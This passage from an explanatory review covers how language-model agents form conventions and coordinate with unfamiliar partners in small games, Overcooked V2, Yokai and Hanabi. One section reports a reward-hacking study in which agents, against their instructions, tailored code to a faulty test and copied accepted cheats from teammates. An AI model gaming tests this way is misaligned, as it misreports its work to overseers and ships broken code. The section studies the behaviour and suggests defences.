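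Larger groups need a stronger force, β, to reach complete agreement. When everyone has chosen the same option, an agent that chooses again switches to another with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of *N* agents, the expected number of dissenters is about *N*e^(−2β), which is below one only if β is greater than (ln *N*)/2. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so groups above a certain size could not agree in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. More capable models generally had higher limits. These models are old by late 2026, and current ones may well have higher limits.

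Every population in these three experiments ran on a single model. The experiments show that copies of a model can form a convention after contact, but not what happens when two companies' agents, each with an established convention, start to interact. The results on committed minorities suggest that the outcome could depend on how firmly each side's agents keep to their convention, as well as on how many agents each side has.

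### When the shared practice is harmful

Agents that copy a successful partner or follow a majority are not particularly likely to end up with a safe practice. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that later work had found groups of individually well-behaved agents settling into harmful shared positions through conformity alone. Removing the conditions that caused the shift did not necessarily reverse it.

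*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how a bad practice spreads, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program and submit it for automatic testing. One of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to the tests anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

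When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In other runs, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

Cheating spread much like a convention, through agents seeing what others had done and what had worked. It is not strictly a convention, though, because it gets past the faulty test whatever the other agents do. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission, or that the cheat may simply show them a method that passes.

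There is evidence for both explanations. In support of the first, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, although they had not been shown any cheat. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such message. But agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. When an audit note said that a cheat's acceptance had been reversed, copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Catching a cheat therefore does not reliably stop other agents from cheating if they can still see how it worked.

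Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

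Warnings reduced cheating, but their timing mattered. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12 per cent when honest agents sent messages pointing out the faulty test, compared with 30 per cent without those messages. In a smaller experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

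Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the effect varied between models. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or every task. In *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

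## Choosing a safe fallback when no convention exists

Agents with no shared convention can still avoid a clash if one of them notices the problem and chooses an action that works whatever convention the other uses. Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models do this, mainly with Cat and Dog, a small game that Hu and colleagues introduced alongside off-belief learning.

As before, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which it is. A correct guess gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal to Bob without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off. She can also give up 5 points to show him the animal, or bail out, which ends the game with 1 point. Bob can bail out for 0.5 points instead of guessing.

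### When a signal is worth the risk

Showing the animal leaves the pair with 5 points. If Alice uses the light and Bob guesses, reading her code correctly with probability *p*, they average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. The light could mean "cat" when on and "dog" when off, or the reverse. If Bob is equally likely to assume either code, the average score is 0, which is worse than bailing out.

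Bob's threshold is lower because he chooses after Alice has sent the signal. He compares 20*p* − 10 with the 0.5 points for bailing out, so he should guess if *p* is above 0.525. Alice also has to allow for the chance that Bob bails out. If he does so one time in five, she should use the light only if *p* is above about 0.81.

Showing the animal still relies on Bob to guess correctly. If he guessed at random even after seeing it, they would average −5. Showing the animal is better than bailing out only if Bob names it correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Almost any competent partner will do that, whatever code it has learned.

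### How language models played

Hayler and colleagues began with text agents, which choose each move from a written description. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that their partners would be independent agents and asked them to score as well as possible with them. Models from different companies still generally scored well below 5 together.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so two copies of it coordinated, but it did badly with other models. In one game, it played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that a guaranteed 5 points was very safe. It still used the light, reasoning that an action like switching something on usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "the natural convention" was for a light to mean a dog, as a kind of warning. It guessed dog without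 considering bailing out, and the pair lost 10 points.

Over-coordination means relying on a convention that the partner may not share. It can happen even with a convention that many people use. In a small version of Hanabi with only one life, Gemini 3 Pro hinted all the 1s in the hand of its partner, GPT-5.2, to point out a red 1 that was ready to play. The hint also covered a useless yellow 1. Many human players follow a rule that hinted cards will all be playable at some point. GPT-5.2 relied on that rule, played the yellow 1 and ended the game with a score of zero.

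The researchers prompted each model 100 times from the same position in Cat and Dog. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for either animal, so Bob learned nothing from it. GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75 per cent of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the cautious solution. They usually showed the animal when playing Alice, and bailed out when playing Bob if they saw only a signal.

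Hayler and colleagues found that many models were reluctant to accept the certain loss of 5 points, even though it leads to a gain of 10. They could not tell how much poor reasoning about the partner contributed to the failures, and how much the models' not noticing that no shared code existed did.

#### Changing the wording

The names of the signals affected what Alice did, although they should not, because renaming the signals doesn't change the payoffs. When "red" and "blue" replaced "on" and "off", the GPT models showed the animal more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think showed it less often. Qwen3-14B also bailed out more as Alice, and translating the game into German strengthened this effect.

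Telling a model that its partner is an identical copy is different, because a model with a consistent code could use it to score 10. GPT-5.2 had no such code, but when told this it went from showing the animal about 75 per cent of the time to 5 per cent, and turned the light on for either animal instead. When the animal was a dog, the two cautious models also showed it only about half the time, down from more than 95 per cent. In this game, the information made models rely on a code they didn't have, which is a risk for developers whose agents often meet one another.

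#### Newer models and more reasoning

The researchers also varied how much some newer models reasoned before acting. The table gives the share of runs in which each model, playing Alice, showed the animal. In almost all the other runs, the model used the light.

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

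More reasoning made a large difference for Claude Opus 5, but it hurt GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at the low reasoning setting to 0.86 at the high one, because it more often invented a shared convention and assumed that its partner would follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2, while Gemini improved between versions. In a later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 games as Alice, which is possible only if it showed the animal every time.

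### Nine small games

Cat and Dog is one of nine games in the study, each of which isolates a particular difficulty.

| Game | What the players have to do |
|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Identify an animal through a free signal or by paying to show it |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds, so that a code can develop |
| Ad Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | Do the same without knowing at first which button produces which signal |
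| Tiny Hanabi | Use a move to tell a partner which card you hold, where one code pays best |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same where two opposite codes pay equally well |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it for more than one turn |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel whose middle has room for only one player |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that meet at one of several equally good cells |
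| Permuted Levers | Choose the same lever as a partner who sees the levers numbered differently |

In the Narrow Tunnel game, players lose a point each turn and cross fastest if one waits while the other passes through the middle. Hayler and colleagues based it on a real stand-off between two self-driving cars. Some of their tests used code agents, which are programs written by a model to play either role. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while in GPT-5.2's program that player goes first.

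Either rule works if both players follow it, but the two programs fail when paired, whichever direction each is heading. If Claude's program heads right and GPT's heads left, both wait. If the directions are reversed, both try to enter the middle at once, and the game blocks them.

Programs from the five models tested often did well in self-play but badly with other programs. In Cat and Dog, they averaged 9.75 in self-play but −0.51 with programs from other companies' models. Different programs from the same model could also clash. Those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.17 in self-play but −7.50 when paired with one another, although the second figure comes from only three pairs.

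Many programs relied on alphabetical order, but that didn't settle which code to use. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", so strict alphabetical order would make "off" mean "cat". Treating off and on as 0 and 1 gives the same code. Other programs put "on" first and used the opposite code. Translation could also reverse the order of the animals, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

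The models wrote each of these programs in a single attempt. Chirra and colleagues have since had much better results with newer models that test and revise their programs.

### When names help and when they get in the way

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the names lead most programs to the same code. The player who moves first holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C. Choosing B earns 8 points if the partner responds sensibly. Using A and C to signal the card earns 10 if the partner reads the signal correctly and nothing otherwise. Signalling is therefore better than choosing B only if the partner is more than 80 per cent likely to read the signal correctly.

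The payoffs don't favour "A means 1, C means 2" over the reverse, so methods that ignore names choose B and earn 8. Programs written by different companies' models mostly chose the alphabetical code and averaged 9.53 when paired with each other. Text agents did less well. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast scored nothing in 21 per cent of games and averaged 7.80, slightly less than the 8 they would have earned by always choosing B.

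*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Hint-Guess, a game where players need shared meanings to do well. Each player has five cards, each marked with a number and a letter, and both players can see all the cards. The hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a clue. The obvious clue for 1B is another 1B or, failing that, a card with a 1 or a B.

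Some clues take more thought to interpret. Suppose that in a smaller game the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. A hinter whose target was 1B would show 1B, so showing 3C suggests that the target is 2A, even though 3C and 2A have nothing in common.

Pairs of university students found the target 75 per cent of the time. Agents trained with other-play found it 35 per cent of the time, and those trained with off-belief learning 27 to 28 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for random play. Neither method uses the resemblance between a clue and its target.

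Ma and colleagues did better with a network that compares the cards' features directly, but some training runs produced agents that matched similar cards and others produced agents that matched dissimilar ones. Agents scored 0.77 or 0.71 when paired within their own group and close to zero when paired with the other. Comparing features ruled out most of the possible codes, but chance still determined which of the remaining two each run learned.

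Text agents built on models from four companies performed as well as the students and nearly always gave the clue a person would give. They sometimes failed because they overcomplicated the game. In one case, the hinter showed 1C because the target was 1C, but Grok 4.1 Fast sorted both hands alphabetically, saw that the clue was second in the hinter's hand, and guessed the second kind of card in its own, 2A. Code agents routinely overcomplicated the game in this way and scored poorly.

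Agents that rely on names can also miss a solution that the payoffs identify. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the only code that always scores 10 uses A for card 2 and C for card 1. GPT-5.2 found it, but Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the more natural-looking A for 1 and B for 2, which scores 9 on average. If Claude's program moves first and plays A to mean 1, GPT's reads it as 2. Programs from different models averaged only 6.48 in this game. They did much better in Tiny Hanabi Fixed because two codes tie for the best score there, so agents could choose the natural-looking one without giving up a better code.

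Hayler and colleagues built the Semantic Selection game to study this conflict. One lever has a payoff of 1.01, and another has a lower payoff but a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Other models varied. Both choices are reasonable, and the difference in payoff is tiny compared with the loss from failing to match.

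### A short instruction that developers can share

Developers could reduce these clashes by agreeing on a few lines of text to include in every agent's prompt. Hayler and colleagues call this text a coordination-friendly definition. Like a shared training rule, it states general principles and doesn't mention any particular game.

The hand-written version tells an agent to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. The agent tests whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the current one, and whether the players, if interchangeable, could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, using the light fails the first test because the opposite code would work just as well, while showing the animal passes.

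Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played Cat and Dog with and without this text. Pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 points without it, while every pair scored 5 in every game with it. Because showing the animal works with any competent partner, an agent that follows the definition benefits in this game even if its partner has never seen the definition.

When they instead gave the models worked examples from three other games, different models averaged about 4.8, which looks almost as good. But Grok 4.5 as Alice and Gemini 3.1 Pro as Bob averaged −1, which implies two wrong guesses in five games.

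The next table shows how often play failed across all nine games, before and after adding the handwritten definition. A failure is a score at or below a threshold set for each game, such as zero in Cat and Dog. The first two columns of results are for text agents playing with copies of themselves, and the last column is for programs written by different companies' models.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 | Programs from different models |
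|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% | 51% → 1% |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% | 39% → 34% |
| Ad Hoc, permuted signals | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% | 28% → 36% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% | 31% → 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% | 3% → 16% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% | 18% → 12% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% | 17% → 11% |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% | 7% → 27% |
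| Permuted Levers | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% | 12% → 14% |

Each text-agent figure comes from only 50 or 100 games, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The definition helped text agents in most games but made little difference to programs outside Cat and Dog. The exception was Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where it made programs worse because it gave them a reason to abandon the alphabetical code they had mostly agreed on.

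The Brittle Bridge results show that the type of failure matters as well as the rate. Grok 4.1 Fast failed more often with the definition, yet its average score improved from about −150 to −16. The agents had stopped breaking the bridge and now failed by deadlocking, each waiting for the other to go first. A collapse loses 1,000 points, so even one in 50 games would have brought the average below −20.

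The definition encourages this deadlock because it discourages roles that the players could swap, even though one of them has to go first. The players can break the deadlock by moving at random. If each steps forward with probability ½ on each turn, exactly one does so half the time, so the average wait for this to happen is two turns. If both step forward, they can retreat, since the bridge survives one turn with both on it. GPT-5.2 wrote a program with random delays of this kind. Without the definition, its programs failed in 8 per cent of games with other models' programs, the lowest rate of the five models.

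#### Letting a model write the definition

Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 search for a better definition by proposing changes to the text over 20 rounds. To score each proposal, they had Grok 4.1 Fast write programs for the games Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and had a critic model revise the programs to follow the proposed definition. They then paired the revised programs and kept the definitions with the best combinations of scores on the two games.

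The winning text is a single sentence, about a third as long as the handwritten one. It recommends "actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations" and warns against actions that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. This advice is close to a safe fallback and does not rule out swappable roles as such.

When Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent, the learned definition worked better than the handwritten one, even though the search had used only programs. It also helped modestly when programs from different models played together. Neither definition improved scores in the small version of Hanabi, so a general reminder to be careful may not be enough in longer games.

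### What caution costs

An agent that always takes the fallback may miss a chance to form a convention, which is called under-coordination. The handwritten definition caused this in Ad Hoc Conventions. The game lasts ten rounds, and showing the answer in every round earns 50 points. Without the definition, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both pairs scored exactly 50.

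A code can quickly make up for the points lost while Bob learns it. For the version with permuted signals, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program in which Alice uses a fixed code from the start. Bob bails out of the first round for 0.5 points, then learns the right answer and works out what the signal meant. If they succeed in every later round, they earn 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5 points. Over *n* rounds, this plan earns 0.5 + 10(*n* − 1), compared with 5*n* for always showing, so it is ahead after two rounds, with 10.5 points to 10.

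But the players also need compatible ways of learning. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote a program in which Alice presses the buttons in alphabetical order in the first two rounds, whatever the answer is. If Bob used Gemini's program, he would take the first press as a clue to the first answer and learn the code backwards half the time.

Off-belief learning would also coordinate too little here. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't develop conventions partway through a game, as people often do. Gessler and colleagues built cooking tasks that require agents to adapt during play, and called for methods that can do so.

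Hayler and colleagues consider under-coordination the lesser problem, because over-coordination can fail catastrophically. The scores in Ad Hoc Conventions allow a rough check of that judgement. The definition lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score by about 46 points a game and removed failures that had occurred in 4 per cent of games. That is worthwhile only if each failure does additional harm equivalent to more than about 1,100 points. By comparison, a wrong guess loses 10 points. For GPT-5.2, which failed more often, the threshold is about 200 points. Both thresholds are very approximate, since 4 per cent is two games out of 50.

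Those figures are for copies of one model, which find it easier to form a code together. Programs from different companies' models averaged only 25 points in the same game without the definition and 36 with it. Even with ten rounds to learn, both groups of strangers would have scored higher with the fallback of showing the answer every time.

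## Coding agents that write policies for unknown partners

The programs that Hayler and colleagues tested in small games often clashed. On 30 November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported that newer models, which could run and revise their code, wrote programs that worked well with unfamiliar partners in harder games, including some where players have to form a convention during play.

### How the agents write a policy

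A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it edit files and run code. Chirra and colleagues used each company's own harness, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. A run has four steps:

1. The agent gets a description of the game, a template for the program and the aim of scoring as well as possible with partners from other runs. It has no access to the internet or to the game's source code.
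2. It writes a program that chooses moves for every role, using only what a player in that role could see and remember.
3. It has the program play with a copy of itself and looks at the scores.
4. It revises the program for up to two hours, logging the reason for each change, and submits the version it expects to do best with strangers.

The submitted program then plays without further help from the language model. Each model did six runs per game. No run had access to another's programs or results, and each run's instructions were worded differently so that programs could not match just because their prompts were identical. Each pair of programs played 1,024 games.

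The self-play scores in step 3 can't reveal a private convention, so the instructions describe them only as a check on competence and warn against "a private convention that succeeds only when both roles use this same policy". In effect, every agent gets a short shared instruction much like the coordination-friendly definition that Hayler and colleagues proposed.

Some agents worked around the limits of self-play on their own. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several imaginary partners with different signalling codes and tested its program with them. Some partners misread the program's signals, so Claude made the program change its signals when a partner seemed confused, and checked that slow partners would not trigger the change. It also limited how many dishes the program would deliver without a signal, although this lowered the score with one imaginary partner from 165 to 153.1. One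 of the imaginary codes remained incompatible. Both revised versions scored 180 in self-play, so the official test did not distinguish them.

### Cooking for a stranger

In Overcooked V2, which Gessler and colleagues designed as a harder test than the original cooking game, two cooks fill a pot, plate the food and deliver it. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The recipe changes at random, and only one of the cooks can see the display that shows it. There are three kinds of kitchen, each in two versions:

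- **Grounded Coordination:** the informed cook can press a button that shows the partner the recipe, at a cost of 5 points.
- **Demo Cook:** there is no button, but the informed cook can put the first ingredient in a shared pot, and the partner can add more of the same.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation:** the informed cook can only signal by moving around or placing items on counters, and these signals have no agreed meaning. Both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code during the game.

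In the kitchens with a button, a private code that the partner reads correctly with probability *p* earns 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 20 points per dish on average. Pressing the button every time leaves 15 points per dish, so the code is better only if *p* is above 0.875.

The table shows average cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method or model. The "best earlier method" is the highest-scoring of six methods: self-play, self-play with more varied starting situations, other-play, and three that train an agent with a population of partners.

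| Kitchen | Self-play training | Other-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 47 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −9 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | −3 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

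A score of 172 in the simple test-time kitchen is equivalent to delivering between eight and nine more correct dishes than wrong ones per game. The self-play agents delivered about four more wrong dishes than correct ones, so they would have scored higher by delivering nothing. Gessler and colleagues saw such agents use codes like placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with an unfamiliar partner, these agents either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

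The comparison leaves out off-belief learning, which Gessler and colleagues expected to do well in the kitchens with a button but struggle in the test-time kitchens, where agents have to adapt to each other and the coding agents' lead is largest. Programs from some runs of the same model still worked poorly together in the test-time kitchens. In the wide one, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play.

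### Working out a code during the game

One of Fable's programs for the wide test-time kitchen begins with 17 possible explanations of the partner's signals. For example, standing on the left might mean the first recipe, or the direction the partner faces might matter. The partner may also not be sending useful signals. The program tracks how the signals change around deliveries and gives more weight to the explanations that fit.

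One of Astra's programs for the informed cook can infer how its partner reads a signal from a single observation. The program assumes that a partner who reads the signal a certain way will cook the matching dish 98 per cent of the time and the other dish 2 per cent of the time. If two opposite readings start out equally likely, seeing which dish the partner cooks raises the probability of the matching reading to 98 per cent.

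If both cooks adapt at once, the informed cook may change the code just as the partner learns it, leaving them no better off than before. Another Fable program guards against this by changing its signal only when there is evidence of confusion: either the pot has stayed empty for 20 steps despite a complete signal, or the partner has added the wrong ingredient after the signal has been in place for 10 steps. It makes at most four changes per game.

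A third Fable program can sometimes do without a code. If the uninformed cook has food ready but has never received a usable signal, it puts an empty plate on a shared counter. The informed cook can fill the plate with the right dish and hand it back for delivery. This is close to a safe fallback, but it works only if the partner understands what the empty plate is for.

Engineers can read these programs to see which conventions they rely on, which is much harder with a trained network. In a more crowded kitchen called Pipeline Cook, one of Astra's programs includes a right-of-way rule. A cook carrying a finished dish goes first, followed by one with raw ingredients and then one with an empty plate. If both cooks are carrying the same kind of item, the second player gives way.

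The rule for ties is arbitrary, and a program that made the first player give way would clash with it. As a backup, Astra's program gives way regardless of the rule if the cooks block each other for more than three steps. It does so for a partly random length of time, so that two cooks that both step aside are less likely to return at the same moment and block each other again.

### Yokai

Because trained agents score close to the maximum in Hanabi, *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) proposed the card game Yokai as a new test. Players take turns peeking at hidden cards and moving them to gather each colour into one group. They can leave hints about the colours, and either player can end the game on their turn if they think the cards are sorted.

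Moves also convey information. If a player puts two cards side by side after peeking at both, the cards may be the same colour. One of Astra's programs uses this as tentative evidence when deciding which cards to inspect or move next, but it ends the game only when it can establish every card's colour without such evidence. Misreading a convention can therefore lead to a poor move, which the players can correct, but not to an irreversible, premature end to the game.

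Each cell in the next table shows the self-play score followed by the cross-play score between runs. A dash means Chirra and colleagues give no result.

| Method or model | 9 cards, perfect memory | 9 cards, imperfect memory | 16 cards, perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 7.5 / 1.6 | – | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Large entropy bonus | 7.5 / 4.1 | – | – |
| Other-play | 6.6 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | – |
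| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 / 2.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 / 4.7 | 4.9 / 4.3 | 6.3 / 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 6.1 / 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 / 7.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 8.2 / 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 7.1 / 6.9 | 8.4 / 8.0 |

Astra matches the best self-play score with nine cards and perfect memory, and its programs score almost as well with unknown partners. With imperfect memory, Astra and Fable both beat the 5.7 that pairs of people averaged, although that average comes from only 25 games.

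### Programs from different companies

Chirra and colleagues also paired programs written by different models. In every Overcooked V2 and Yokai configuration they tested, the cross-play scores between models were higher than the best score an earlier method had achieved between its own runs. The comparison favored the earlier methods, which only had to coordinate with agents trained in the same way.

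The most capable models worked best together, and Astra with Fable was the highest-scoring pair across the games. Chirra and colleagues ranked seven models by how well their programs played with other models' programs, where 1 is best. Averaged over 11 test environments, Fable ranked 1.9 and Astra 2.1, while the weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked 7.0. Some pairs still scored noticeably lower together than each program did with a copy of itself.

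The ranking covers models from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The programs also had more in common than rival developers' programs might, because one team supplied the game descriptions, the program template and the goal. Two robot makers might describe the same corridor differently, or give their robots sensors that pick up different signals.

All these games also give both players the same score, so no convention favors one program over the other. Chirra and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world.

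### The effect of the stated aim

In a separate experiment, Chirra and colleagues asked some agents to maximise their self-play score instead. They kept the models, the harness and the computing budget the same, but submitted the version of each program that scored highest in self-play.

When told to maximise self-play, more capable models scored higher in Overcooked V2 but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they were better at exploiting private conventions. When told to maximise cross-play, more capable models became more compatible. Better models therefore don't automatically produce more compatible agents. A company that asks a strong model to optimise its own fleet may end up with robots that work less well with other companies' robots.

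Weaker models told to maximise self-play could still score higher with themselves than stronger models scored with unknown partners. An inability to write a program that cooks therefore doesn't fully explain the weaker models' poor cross-play.

The experiment doesn't show how much the warning about private conventions contributed, because the aim, the warning and the way of choosing the final version all changed together.

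### Hanabi with conventions in plain language

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave some agents the first level of the H-group conventions, a published set that many players use. Under these conventions, a hint about the card that a player would normally discard next may mean "keep this", while most other hints mean "play this".

The agents' programs then played with a bot that Hanabi players had built to follow the same conventions, and with two bots trained on people's games. The table shows average scores in two-player games, where a game scores zero if the team loses all its lives.

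| Agent | Other runs of the same method | Convention-following bot | Bots trained on people's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large entropy bonus | 24.43 | 4.41 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no conventions | 19.43 | 12.09 | 17.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.11 | 19.98 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |

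The trained agents score almost perfectly with their own kind but only about 4 or 5 with the convention-following bot. Fable scores 14.87 with the bot even without instructions, and 20.25 when given instructions. The second score is close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together, so most of the incompatibility is gone.

The conventions also let programs make moves that depend on several players understanding the same rule. One is the finesse, which needs at least three players. Suppose the red stack has reached 1, Bob holds the red 2 without knowing it, and Carol holds the red 3. Alice gives Carol a hint about her red card. Bob sees that the red 3 can't be played yet, infers that he must have the red 2, and plays it. Carol then plays the red 3. Astra's programs almost never tried a finesse without the conventions, but with them they tried one in 43 per cent of the cases where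 it was possible, and the other two players completed it about three-quarters of the time.

But a written convention only helps with partners that use it. When Fable had the H-group instructions, its score with the bots trained on people's games fell from 19.34 to 18.17.

Conventions can also lower scores if agents apply them badly. When GPT-5.5's programs played with one another, they scored 12.97 without the conventions and 7.42 with them. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the score fell from 13.19 to 0.93. Four stronger models were also better at recalling the H-group conventions than at applying them. In a quiz, they earned 83 to 89 per cent of the points for recalling the rules but 42 to 75 per cent on worked examples.

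#### Combining a program with a trained network

The coding agents' best self-play score in Hanabi was 21.93, well above the 17.5 that Chirra and colleagues cite from *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026). That paper tested language models with specialised supporting software and let teams keep their points after losing all their lives. Trained networks score higher than the coding agents, at above 24. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write a program that tracks everything a long series of moves implies, whereas a network can learn to do this from billions of steps of play.

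They therefore trained a network in self-play while encouraging it to choose the same moves as a coding agent's program. Training lowers the total

L = L_SP + λ L_CE

where L_SP falls as the self-play score rises, and L_CE is the average of −ln(*q*), with *q* the probability that the network gives to the program's move. They set λ to 0.2. If the network gives the program's move a probability of 90 per cent, the penalty is about 0.02, but at 1 per cent it is about 0.92. The network can still depart from the program where doing so improves the score enough.

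The hybrid based on Astra's program averaged 24.14 with hybrids from other runs, 21.97 with the convention-following bot and 21.75 with the bots trained on people's games. The last two scores are the highest of any method in the study. The program steers self-play towards a convention that people have published. In five-player games, however, the hybrid scored 20.03 with the convention-following bot, slightly less than the 20.91 of Astra's program alone.

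### Did the models already know the answers?

Models may have read about these games during training. Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, describe their difficulties and draw their layouts. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six. GPT-6 Astra named none and scored about 10 per cent overall, yet its programs had beaten every earlier method in all six kitchens. No model drew a layout exactly.

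Two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, gave a more direct test because the models could not have read about them.

| Model or method | Block Grid: self-play | Block Grid: cross-play | Pipeline Cook: self-play | Pipeline Cook: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 90 | 31 | 80 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 45 | 64 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
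| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

The coding agents lost far less than the trained agents when they played with strangers, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain their results. Shared background knowledge may still help them coordinate. For example, two models could both link the left-hand counter with the first recipe because people usually list things from left to right.

### Why the earlier programs failed

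Chirra and colleagues tested two of the differences from the earlier study, newer models and the chance to revise. They compared programs a model wrote in one go with programs it revised after seeing self-play scores. The table gives cross-play scores for two of the games.

| Model | Simple test-time kitchen: one go | Simple test-time kitchen: revised | Nine-card Yokai: one go | Nine-card Yokai: revised |
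|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 155 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 155 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Both differences matter. Even with a program written in one go, Astra beat the strongest trained agents in nine of ten environments, the exception being Hanabi. Revision raised the cross-play score in 25 of 30 comparisons. The first program an agent submitted for testing beat the one written in one go in only 8 of 30, so the benefit seems to come from seeing the scores rather than from the harness.

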